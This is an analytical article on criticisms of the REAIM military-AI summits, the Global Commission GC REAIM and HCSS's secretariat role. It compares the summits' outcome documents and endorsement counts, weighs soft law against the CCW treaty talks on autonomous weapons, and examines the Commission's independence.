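# Criticisms of HCSS, GC REAIM and the REAIM summits as military AI governance

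## The summits, the Commission and the role of HCSS

Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in 2023. Ministers, diplomats, companies, academics and campaigners attend. At each summit, states may endorse an outcome document, which contains principles and recommendations but creates no legal duties. Lawyers call such texts soft law. A legally binding instrument, by contrast, is a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it.

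Alongside the summits, the Dutch foreign ministry set up an expert body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM, or the Commission). The ministry asked a Dutch think tank, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), to serve as its secretariat. Campaigners and academics have criticised the whole arrangement, mainly because it produces guidance instead of the law they want.

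### What military AI covers

Military AI includes more than weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to a human, who formally decides. Because a human makes that decision, a treaty on autonomous weapons alone might not cover decision-support systems, even those that help to choose whom to attack. Further from the battlefield, armed forces use AI for training, information management and logistics.

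REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the outcome document of the Seoul summit, covers this whole range and identifies five uses that deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The states that endorsed it also affirmed that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which among other things requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants.

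REAIM's wide scope was partly a reaction to an older, narrower forum. Since 2016 a Group of Governmental Experts has met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The group agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019 but made little progress towards a ban, according to Just Security's account of the first REAIM summit, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to broaden the conversation beyond those talks, according to the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025).

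GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) later justified the wider scope by arguing that international initiatives had concentrated on either civilian AI or autonomous weapons, and had neglected the broader strategic effects of AI in armed forces. The idea of "responsible AI" was older than the summits. The United States adopted ethical principles for all its military uses of AI in 2020, and NATO agreed on its own principles in 2021. Just Security described the first summit as the point at which the concept reached a wider group of states.

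### The three summits and their documents

| Summit | Hosts | Outcome document | Main content | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Call to Action | Shared concerns; invitations to continue dialogue, build knowledge and write national policies | 57 or 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | South Korea, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom | Blueprint for Action | Principles on law, human responsibility, reliability and human involvement; human control over nuclear weapons use | 61 at the close, later 63 | Yes | No |
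| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Spain | Pathways to Action | Practical steps on testing, training, legal review, record-keeping and trust between states | 35 on the day, 40 by 26 February, later 45 | No | No |

Endorsement figures for the summits vary depending on who counted and when. For The Hague, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* (Reuters) gave a first-day figure of more than 60, while Just Security counted 57 states and GC REAIM counted 58. For Seoul, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) gave a figure of 61 when the summit closed, and the Commission's later figure is 63.

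The number of countries endorsing the A Coruña declaration has kept rising. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), put it at 35 of the 85 attending countries. Three weeks later, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu counted 40 in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The host's own list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45 names. It includes Austria, which supports a ban on autonomous weapons and had declined to endorse the Call to Action in 2023.

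Attendance changed much less than endorsement. Eighty states joined the ministerial roundtable in The Hague, more than 90 sent representatives to Seoul and 85 came to A Coruña. The number of endorsers was about 70 per cent of the number of attending states at the first two summits and a little over half at the third, even with the late additions. RSIS called this fall a cause for concern.

China and the United States left at different points. China signed in The Hague. It did not support the Seoul text, Joyce Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, China objected mainly to the passage on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons.

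The United States endorsed both early documents. It also used the first summit to launch its own Political Declaration, whose 12 guidelines for military AI were more specific than anything in the Call to Action. Work on that declaration stopped after the change of administration in 2025, and that October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. Delegates told Reuters that some other governments hesitated at A Coruña because they were unsure where relations between the United States and Europe were heading. Russia has been outside the process since the Dutch organisers did not invite it in 2023.

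The documents grew more practical from one summit to the next. The Call to Action that REAIM (2023) issued in The Hague has 25 points, and most of the first sixteen record what its endorsers acknowledge, recognise or see a need for. The endorsers committed to working to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. They also acknowledged that a state may put itself at a military disadvantage if it adopts AI too slowly and may do inadvertent harm if it adopts AI without enough testing, a tension that runs through the later texts too. The remaining nine points are the call itself. They invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles, and encourage companies to share good practice within the limits of national security and commercial confidentiality.

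The REAIM Blueprint for Action was more substantive, with 20 points on international security, putting responsible AI into practice and future governance. The states that endorsed it affirmed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine and that people must keep an appropriate degree of involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force. They encouraged legal reviews and measures to build confidence between states. They called it especially crucial to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons use. The text also reassures armed forces and their suppliers that work on responsible AI can run in parallel with research and innovation and need not hamper them.

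The REAIM Pathways to Action reads more like a checklist for a defence ministry. Its 28 paragraphs include recommendations that states:

- test systems against defined uses, and consider assessing the risks before deployment;
- review AI-enabled weapons for compliance with their legal obligations;
- keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents;
- train operators and commanders before a system enters operational use;
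- appoint a national contact, for example a Chief Responsible AI Officer.

The endorsing states agreed that decision-support software should support human judgement and not replace it, though they let the degree of human involvement depend on context. They proposed voluntary information exchanges, joint exercises and crisis communication arrangements between states. They also asked governments to anticipate advances, up to artificial superintelligence, that might outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe. The document they endorsed omits the Seoul summit's passage on nuclear weapons.

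Harjani and Liu doubted in February 2026 whether a fourth summit would follow. In June, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced in Geneva that Nairobi would host one in April 2027. Etyang (2026) reported in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* that it will be the first in Africa and that Thigo promised a focus on practical implementation and capacity building. In an October 2026 statement, *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, Kenya's Ministry of Defence gave the dates as 14 and 15 April.

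The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the summits, have also taken the issue to the United Nations, where every member state has a seat. They sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the second provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

### How the Commission works and what HCSS does

The Dutch foreign minister announced the Commission at the 2023 summit. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) gave it a broad two-year mandate to raise awareness, clarify how to define AI in the military domain, and determine how states and companies can develop, manufacture and deploy the technology responsibly. The Commission was also to set out the conditions for effective governance.

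The Commission describes its purpose more diplomatically, as promoting mutual understanding among the many communities that work on the subject. It also says it must give concrete recommendations to states, militaries and industry. Neither description gives it power over governments, which decide which recommendations to adopt.

Byung-se Yun agreed to chair the Commission in early 2024. From July 2024, the commissioners met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe, often alongside a public symposium. An advisory group of experts supplied policy notes. The Commission's report came out in September 2025.

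HCSS took on the secretariat at the foreign ministry's request, according to its account of the Seoul summit (HCSS, 2024). Michel Rademaker headed the secretariat and Tim Sweijs served as scientific adviser. Sofia Romansky coordinated the project and was the report's penholder, the person who keeps the draft and works contributions into it. HCSS identifies her as one of its analysts in *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea*. In their foreword to the report, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers thanked the secretariat for facilitating the research and drafting.

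The chair and commissioners are formally responsible for the Commission's report, and they declared that its views and conclusions were theirs alone. Five commissioners made up the drafting committee. Governments, not HCSS, host the summits and decide whether to endorse the outcome documents. A criticism of the Call to Action is therefore mainly a criticism of states, while a criticism of the report applies to the commissioners and, to the extent that HCSS shaped the text as penholder, to HCSS. The Commission's membership and HCSS's funding also matter, mainly to critics who think states control the agenda.

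### *Responsible by Design*

The report's central idea is responsibility by design. Under this approach, developers and armed forces build legal and ethical compliance into a system, and into the institution that will use it, from the earliest stage of development instead of checking for it once the system is finished. A military that followed it would decide early who answers for a targeting tool's recommendations and what operators must understand about the tool's limits.

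GC REAIM set out three guiding principles:

1. The development and use of military AI must comply with international law, with widely shared ethical principles as a guide, so as to preserve human life and peace for present and future generations.
2. Developers and users must follow systematic processes of design, development and testing throughout a system's life, and must engineer it so that ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions stays with human operators.
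3. Institutions must enable the people who develop and use these systems to make informed decisions, through continuous training and through design and testing features that improve understanding and oversight.

Five core recommendations turn the principles into tasks:

1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law, which includes translating those principles into enough detail to mark out unlawful uses.
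2. Agree, at a legally binding level, that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control. The commissioners suggested either national policy declarations or an international agreement as the route.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with training and rigorous testing to back them up.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society. A yearly REAIM meeting could be the starting point, and the dialogue could later find a home in an existing secretariat or the UN system.
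5. Build a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states develop their own capacity.

At A Coruña, the endorsing states took note of the report and adopted much of its language on design. RSIS found that the Pathways to Action reflected all three principles but only the first and third recommendations.

### The critics

The best-known organised critic is Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations working in over 70 countries. It seeks a new treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapon systems. Its campaigners attend REAIM summits, and at A Coruña they called for laws on military AI instead of "unenforceable guidelines". Elizabeth Minor, the coalition's head of policy, argued there that the use of unregulated military AI in Gaza and Ukraine already shows the danger, and that the wider range of tools discussed at REAIM needs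 the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons.

Campaigners and academics who criticise the REAIM process repeatedly raise four objections. Governments can endorse REAIM's principles without accepting any legal duty to follow them. It avoids prohibitions, even on uses of AI that critics consider unacceptable under any safeguards. The states that steer it include those whose military programmes it ought to restrain. And by asking how armed forces can use AI responsibly, it makes military AI seem normal before anyone has settled whether they should use it at all.

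## The objection that REAIM is voluntary and prohibits nothing

Stop Killer Robots has made much the same complaint at all three summits. In 2023 it told Gizmodo that the Call to Action offered a "vague and incorrect vision" of military AI, without clear rules or limits. Safe Ground, an Australian rights group, called the meeting a missed opportunity. Gizmodo reported that most CCW states had shown interest in new law on autonomous weapons the year before, but that the effort had failed largely because the United States, China and Russia opposed it. The United States and China then endorsed the Call to Action, which did not require them to give anything up.

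By the Seoul summit, the campaign had a more specific argument. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), it cited reports that Israel had used a decision-support system to suggest people to strike in Gaza, and that the United States had used such systems to identify targets in Iraq and Syria. It wanted governments to state whether these practices were acceptable and what would make a use of military AI "responsible". If they could not, it saw little point in the discussions. It also urged states not to let initiatives like REAIM distract them from making a treaty. With the CCW talks stalling, it wanted the UN General Assembly, where a small minority cannot block a decision, to open negotiations.

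The Blueprint for Action covers decision support, but the states that endorsed it did not pass judgement on any existing targeting practice.

At A Coruña, Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the two earlier documents contained neither binding rules nor advice to governments that new ones were needed. The second criticism is harder to answer than the first, because diplomats often use non-binding texts to call for binding ones. The endorsing states could have done that at any of the summits without taking on obligations themselves.

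A government can endorse a REAIM text, continue its existing programmes and describe them as responsible, because the text sets no threshold that those programmes could fail to meet. The degree of human involvement depends on context, and each state judges the context for itself. A government that changes its mind does not have to withdraw. The United States endorsed the first two documents but did not endorse the third, and no other state had legal grounds to object.

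### The American declaration is a separate document

Some of the harshest criticism from February 2023 was aimed at the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched at the Hague summit, rather than at the Call to Action. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said this was no time to "tinker with flawed political declarations". Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots described the declaration as the most backward position any state had taken in years, and worse than what American diplomats were saying in the UN talks. The campaign objected that the declaration permitted states to develop and use autonomous weapons without saying what the limits were. Gizmodo reported these remarks alongside reactions to the Call to Action, which makes them easy to confuse.

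The United States wrote the declaration, and states that endorsed the Call to Action did not automatically endorse the declaration too. Stop Killer Robots itself later conflated the two, writing in 2024 that the texts launched in The Hague fell "woefully short" of calling for treaty negotiations. That criticism is fair to both texts, but Noor's charge of backsliding applies only to the American one.

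### What the Commission wants states to make binding

In its report, GC REAIM went further than any summit document by asking states for a "legally binding" commitment to human control of nuclear weapons use, but it accepted national policy declarations as an alternative to an international agreement.

These routes differ in how firmly they bind a state. A government can usually issue or rescind a policy declaration on its own. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that a state's public declaration can bind it legally if the state intends to be bound. But governments seldom intend that when they announce defence policy, and the Commission's wording does not require it. A state could therefore follow the recommendation fully without creating any legal duty.

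A declaration would also change little for governments that already hold this position. The commissioners noted that several nuclear powers do, and that China and the United States agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An international agreement would demand more, but the commissioners made that part of the recommendation optional.

On autonomous weapons, none of the Commission's three principles or five core recommendations calls for a new ban. The commissioners relied instead on the law that already exists. International humanitarian law prohibits weapons that:

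- cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- cannot be directed at a specific military target, or have effects that nobody can limit;
- cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

The commissioners argued that an AI system in any of these categories is already unlawful, as any other weapon would be. The main safeguard is that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons, and each state conducts its own review.

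This is a sound account of the law, but it does not answer the campaigners' objection. The existing prohibitions concern what a weapon does to its victims and surroundings. Stop Killer Robots also objects to how a weapon selects its victims, and considers any system unacceptable if it reduces a person to a data point for killing. A drone that picks out enemy soldiers without human involvement and rarely makes a mistake might well pass a legal review under the rules the Commission describes, but the campaign would still want to prohibit it.

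The commissioners noted that a "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some systems and regulates the rest, is gaining international support. They quoted a UN advisory body that says states should mark some uses of AI as unlawful, including letting it select and engage targets autonomously. Their footnotes also cite works by two commissioners, Mary Ellen O'Connell and Stuart Russell, with titles that call for a ban on such weapons. Yet the closest thing to a prohibition in the core recommendations is a request that states translate legal and ethical principles into enough detail to "delineate unlawful uses of AI". The most likely explanation seems to be that a divided group compromised.

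Some of the report's evidence also supports the objection. The commissioners wrote that AI might in theory help armed forces obey the law, but that studies of actual practice show repeated failures, including misclassifying civilians and inadequately assessing proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage). A campaigner can reasonably ask why law that armed forces already break should be enough. The Commission proposes improving compliance through design, testing and training. This has some merit, since a new treaty would not by itself make armed forces more careful. But a specific rule, such as a ban on machines choosing human targets, would make some violations easier to identify than a general duty to take precautions does.

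### What the third summit took from the report

States had their first chance to act on the Commission's advice at A Coruña. According to RSIS's comparison, they took up two of the five core recommendations, on law and ethics and on national policies. They left out the permanent dialogue, the expert network and the agreement on nuclear weapons. The recommendation on nuclear weapons was the only one of the five that contained the words "legally binding".

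Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, who made the comparison, did not find the omission surprising. They argued that nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to set conditions on how they use their arsenals, and a UN vote supports that argument. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. RSIS noted that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Only a year earlier, the American and Chinese presidents had accepted the underlying principle of human control, though the US administration had since changed. Nuclear powers appear much more willing to describe human control as their own policy than to let other states make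 it a shared rule.

Harjani and Liu gave a more mundane reason for the omission of the two institutional proposals, which is that new multilateral bodies require money and staff. States can keep meeting without such a paragraph, as they plan to do in Nairobi. The nuclear omission matters more because endorsing states said in Seoul that human control of nuclear weapons use was especially crucial. Leaving it out of the 2026 text is therefore a retreat from REAIM's own earlier position as well as from the Commission's.

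### The case for voluntary texts

Defenders of soft law point out that binding rules have been blocked for years. A voluntary text doesn't need unanimity, and it can cover decision-support software, cyber operations and other uses that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave out. RSIS also treats endorsement as a measure of how far governments support limits on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea have since included some of REAIM's ideas in General Assembly resolutions, where far more states can respond to them.

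The Commission's report explains more fully how this might work. It is also the closest thing to an answer from HCSS, which supplied the report's penholder and scientific adviser. The commissioners argued that norms, meaning shared understandings of appropriate behaviour, can grow from the bottom up. Defence ministries decide what to require from suppliers, how to test a targeting tool and when to let an operator overrule it. If enough of them make similar choices, other armed forces and manufacturers will come to expect those choices, and technical standards can then codify them.

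The legal version of this argument is stronger. States already have a duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or redress harm. GC REAIM argued that what this duty requires changes as risks change, and that states must take up best practices, technical guidelines and expert consensus as they emerge. On that reading, a voluntary recommendation can acquire legal weight indirectly. For example, once it is normal to keep audit trails for targeting software, a state that keeps none will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

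The commissioners acknowledged the main limit of this mechanism, which is that due diligence does not change the substantive rules. It can raise the standard of care a state must show when it uses an autonomous weapon, but it cannot make the weapon unlawful. It also works slowly and requires a court, ally or parliament willing to hold a government to that standard. Armed forces keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

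There is a little evidence so far that the voluntary and treaty tracks share language. States affirmed in Seoul that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and the draft text that the CCW expert group discussed in May 2025 contains the same idea. The expert group had already adopted a version of it in 2019, however, so REAIM spread the principle but did not invent it. Harjani and Liu want the process to survive, but they come close to the campaigners' position in concluding that another summit may need to move beyond outcome documents and towards concrete ways of putting guardrails in place. Otherwise, they wrote, states would remain unconstrained in their pursuit of strategic advantage.

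### What the American and Chinese refusals show

Both sides can cite the result at A Coruña in their favor. Critics can argue that it removes the best excuse for a weak text. If states at REAIM avoided binding rules to keep the major military powers involved, they gave up those rules without securing that involvement. China, for example, objected to the nuclear passage in Seoul and still did not endorse the 2026 document, which left the passage out.

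Defenders can reply that governments do not bother to reject a text that places no demands on them. If the United States and China will not endorse voluntary recommendations on testing and record-keeping, they are very unlikely to ratify a treaty. RSIS added that two middle powers began the process and that middle powers can sustain it.

The defenders are right that endorsement has some political drawbacks, but these may not come from the content of the text. The United States had changed its approach to military AI after a change of administration, and its relations with Europe were poor at the time of the summit, so its refusal to endorse in February 2026 is weak evidence that it objected to particular paragraphs. The critics' point about reach is harder to answer. Without the United States, China or Russia, REAIM now has roughly the membership that a treaty among willing states would have,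 and such a treaty would at least bind its members.

That kind of treaty has precedents. States that had lost patience with the CCW went outside it to negotiate bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A comparable ban on autonomous weapons would not directly restrain those three, but supporters hope it would stigmatise the weapons and affect what allies and manufacturers are willing to do.

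### How the treaty talks have fared

The campaigners' preferred route has produced large majorities but so far no treaty. In October 2023, the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, joined the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross in appealing for new law. Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots at the time. The two renewed their appeal in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

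The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In 2024 the vote was 161 in favour, 3 against and 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). That December the full Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that created a new UN forum for discussing the weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In 2025 Stop Killer Robots reported a vote of 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Support rose to 163 states in 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

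These figures overstate the support for a ban. General Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate, and in 2025 the states voting in favour asked only that the CCW complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for only 42 countries that considered the draft text in Geneva a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That group is still considerably larger than the one that has endorsed the Pathways to Action.

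The Netherlands led the drafting in Geneva, where it chaired the expert group and had presented successive versions of the text since 2024. Dutch diplomats were working on both REAIM and the treaty talks, which weakens the claim that REAIM distracts from those talks, at least for the country that founded it. On 4 September 2026, the last scheduled day of the group's session, diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The Dutch foreign minister announced an agreed text the next day. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

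The decision then fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November, which could authorise negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked states to support a mandate for a new protocol to the convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and midway through the week Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 parties, but it works by consensus, so majority support was not enough to open negotiations.

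Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the final hours. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that the majority repeatedly made concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

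States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, by consensus and without deciding whether it would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported mixed reactions. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement but conceded that it could be viewed less favourably. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

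The outcome supports the defenders of soft law on one point, since governments did block a treaty in the CCW. It does not support the idea that REAIM caused the failure, because the main obstruction came from Russia, which takes no part in the summits, and from the United States, which had already stopped endorsing their texts. But REAIM's supporters can no longer easily contrast practical guidelines with an unrealistic treaty, because nearly a hundred states in Geneva were prepared to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons. Løvold concluded that those serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

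Stop Killer Robots also wants binding law on the decision-support systems it cited in Gaza, Iraq and Syria. The November mandate concerns only lethal autonomous weapons, so even a successful treaty might have left those systems out.

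## The objection that states set the agenda

Critics who say that states steer REAIM can mean that host governments decide what the summits discuss and whom to invite, that the Commission worked closely with some of the governments it was advising, or that defence and foreign ministries are among HCSS's largest clients. Each claim needs its own evidence, because hosts could control a summit tightly even if their expert advisers were independent, and a think tank can depend on a ministry without having much say in what a summit decides.

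### Who runs the summits

The hosts of a REAIM summit send the invitations and draft the outcome document. Some of the most useful criticism of this arrangement comes from governments that take part in the summits. In 2025 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) facilitated five regional consultations for Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands. Yasmin Afina set out the participants' views in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026).

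Several complaints concerned procedure. A few states wanted to know how the hosts decide whom to invite. Some hosts had sent invitations to different ministries of the same government, which caused friction between the ministries. Participants also mentioned visa problems and the reliance on English. A few states had first seen the text of the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit, though others had joined online consultations on a draft. Seeing a text late is a problem because a government may need clearance from several ministries before endorsing it. Slow clearance may partly explain why endorsements of the A Coruña document rose from 35 to 45 after the summit.

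Some other participants saw REAIM as Western-led and worried about double standards. A significant number, from several regions, doubted that a forum outside the UN could remain a suitable place for governments to deliberate. For smaller countries the concern is partly practical, since they have few diplomats and would rather send them to the UN.

Afina usually doesn't give names or exact numbers, so it is hard to tell how common each complaint was. But South Korea and Spain paid for the study, and Afina had served on the Commission's expert advisory group. If these ties affected the account, they more likely softened the complaints than exaggerated them.

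Participants in the consultations also disagreed about nuclear weapons. Several Latin American and Caribbean states, whose region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, objected to the nuclear passage in the Seoul text because they feared it could legitimise the weapons' existence. Participants from elsewhere thought REAIM was a good place to discuss AI and nuclear weapons informally. The regional objections complicate RSIS's explanation that the 2026 document omits the passage because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. Some states without nuclear weapons had also opposed the passage, for nearly the opposite reason.

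Some participants wanted more on human involvement than the Pathways to Action eventually included. They asked when a human must take part in an attack, and whether pressing a button counts as taking part.

The hosts can reply that they held two rounds of consultations, the first in 2024 in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online, and the second in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. RSIS considered inclusiveness perhaps the most important feature of the first round, because it gave smaller and poorer countries a voice. There is also some evidence that the consultations influenced national policy. African participants reported that many of their countries' military AI strategies had emerged in 2024 and 2025, and they partly credited the consultations. Many states that did not endorse the Blueprint for Action kept coming to the meetings.

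Even with consultation, the hosts still control the drafting. The Latin American and Caribbean meeting, where participants objected especially sharply to the earlier texts, ended only eight weeks before the A Coruña summit.

### Taking military AI to the UN

At the first REAIM summit, in 2023, China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters, although it also endorsed the summit's Call to Action. The main argument for the UN is legitimacy. Every member state has a right to attend the General Assembly, under rules it already knows, whereas a REAIM host can leave a country out, as the Netherlands did with Russia.

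The Netherlands and South Korea responded by taking the subject to the General Assembly. Their first resolution, 79/239 of December 2024, led to a report by the Secretary-General, for which governments, companies, academics and campaigners submitted views. In 2025, the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the First Committee, proposed three days of informal exchanges open to all of these groups. The Assembly agreed in resolution 80/58.

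The exchange took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The UN's disarmament office told governments beforehand that the resolution opened the exchange to all member and observer states, the Red Cross, academia, civil society and industry (UNODA, 2026). Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, took part and published its own recommendations in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026).

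Small Wars Journal (2026) contrasted the meeting, which an overwhelming majority of the General Assembly had supported, with earlier talks on military AI, which individual states or organisations had started outside any formal UN process. RSIS rejected the suggestion that the UN track was a rival and had drawn support away from A Coruña, because REAIM's two founders had sponsored both resolutions.

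This answers the complaint about exclusion well but the complaint about control less completely, because the same two governments proposed the resolutions and the meeting. Other states could still seek amendments to the resolutions or vote against them, as the United States did in 2025. They have no comparable right at a REAIM summit.

The Geneva exchange also had less to decide, because the resolution did not ask states to negotiate a text. UNODA was to write a factual summary for the First Committee. A government that disliked REAIM's principles could therefore criticise them at the UN but could not yet replace them. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an article first published on Just Security, argued that the exchange could lead to a more permanent forum open to all states, though the great powers' reluctance to make norms together would be an obstacle. The Geneva Centre for Security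 Policy republished the article without endorsing its views.

In autumn 2026, South Korea's government website reported that the UN had adopted another joint Korean-Dutch resolution (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). This was presumably the First Committee's vote, since the full Assembly adopted the resolutions of the previous two years in December.

### The Commission's members and its drafts

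Most of the evidence about the Commission's independence is in its own report, which contains the Dutch ministers' foreword and lists those who commented on drafts in two rounds. The first round, in February and March 2025, was a "red teaming" exercise, which normally means asking outsiders to look for weaknesses. The second, in July and August, was a "silent procedure", a diplomatic term that usually means a text stands unless somebody objects before a deadline.

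Ten ministries sent comments, all from the governments of Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. All six governments had hosted or co-hosted a summit, or were about to.

GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, written for the UN Secretary-General, reports that the Commission also contributed to governments' Blueprint for Action and would work with Spain towards the third summit. The British foreign office supported the Commission's work and the production of 19 expert policy notes. HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert Policy Note Series* states that Britain funded the notes but that the experts had full discretion over their topics.

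A host government could therefore get the Commission's help with a summit text, comment on the Commission's report and then decide how much of it to adopt. This relationship is closer than the word "independent" might suggest.

The membership points in the other direction. The chair, Byung-se Yun, is a former South Korean foreign minister, but most of the 17 commissioners are academics, and at least five have publicly supported strict limits or a ban on autonomous weapons:

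- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made to promote a ban.
- Toby Walsh, also a computer scientist, helped to organise open letters against such weapons in 2015 and 2017.
- Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer, has argued for banning autonomous killing.
- Denise Garcia, a political scientist, published "The Case Against Killer Robots" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2014.
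- Thompson Chengeta, a lawyer, has worked with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group that helped to found Stop Killer Robots.

Garcia and Chengeta also sat on the five-member drafting committee. So did Michael Horowitz, who had worked at the Pentagon on its 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, which regulates them without banning them. The other two were the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven and Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez, who had served on the UN's advisory body on AI. A committee with these members was unlikely to write a report simply to suit a government.

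Few commissioners worked directly for a state, but Ng Pak Shun was a brigadier general at Singapore's defence ministry, which also commented on the drafts.

HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* places commissioners in every region, but their employers seem less widely spread. The map lists Garcia, who worked at a university in Boston, under Latin America, and Chengeta, who worked at one in Liverpool, under Africa. Five commissioners held posts at American universities and three at British ones. Two of the Commission's five meetings took place alongside NATO summits, in Washington in 2024 and The Hague in 2025. These affiliations and venues help to explain why some states perceive the wider initiative as Western-led, but they don't make the commissioners spokesmen for Western governments, and several commissioners criticise those governments.

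People outside national governments also commented on the drafts. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants new law on autonomous weapons, sent comments through a staff member. People from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (a research and advocacy group) and the NATO Innovation Fund also commented, as did Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has criticised the military use of commercial AI models. The list of commenters does not include Stop Killer Robots.

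The list shows who had access to the drafts, but not what they commented or what changed as a result, so it cannot show who had influence. A ministry might have removed a whole recommendation or only corrected the name of a weapon. The commissioners' statement that the report reflects their "independent judgement" does not resolve this, because a commission that had deferred to its sponsors would probably publish the same statement.

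The finished text is limited, indirect evidence against this objection. Although Britain has nuclear weapons, paid for the policy notes and commented on the drafts, the commissioners asked for a legally binding commitment to human control over nuclear use. But they accepted national policy declarations as an alternative, and Britain had already made such a commitment in 2022.

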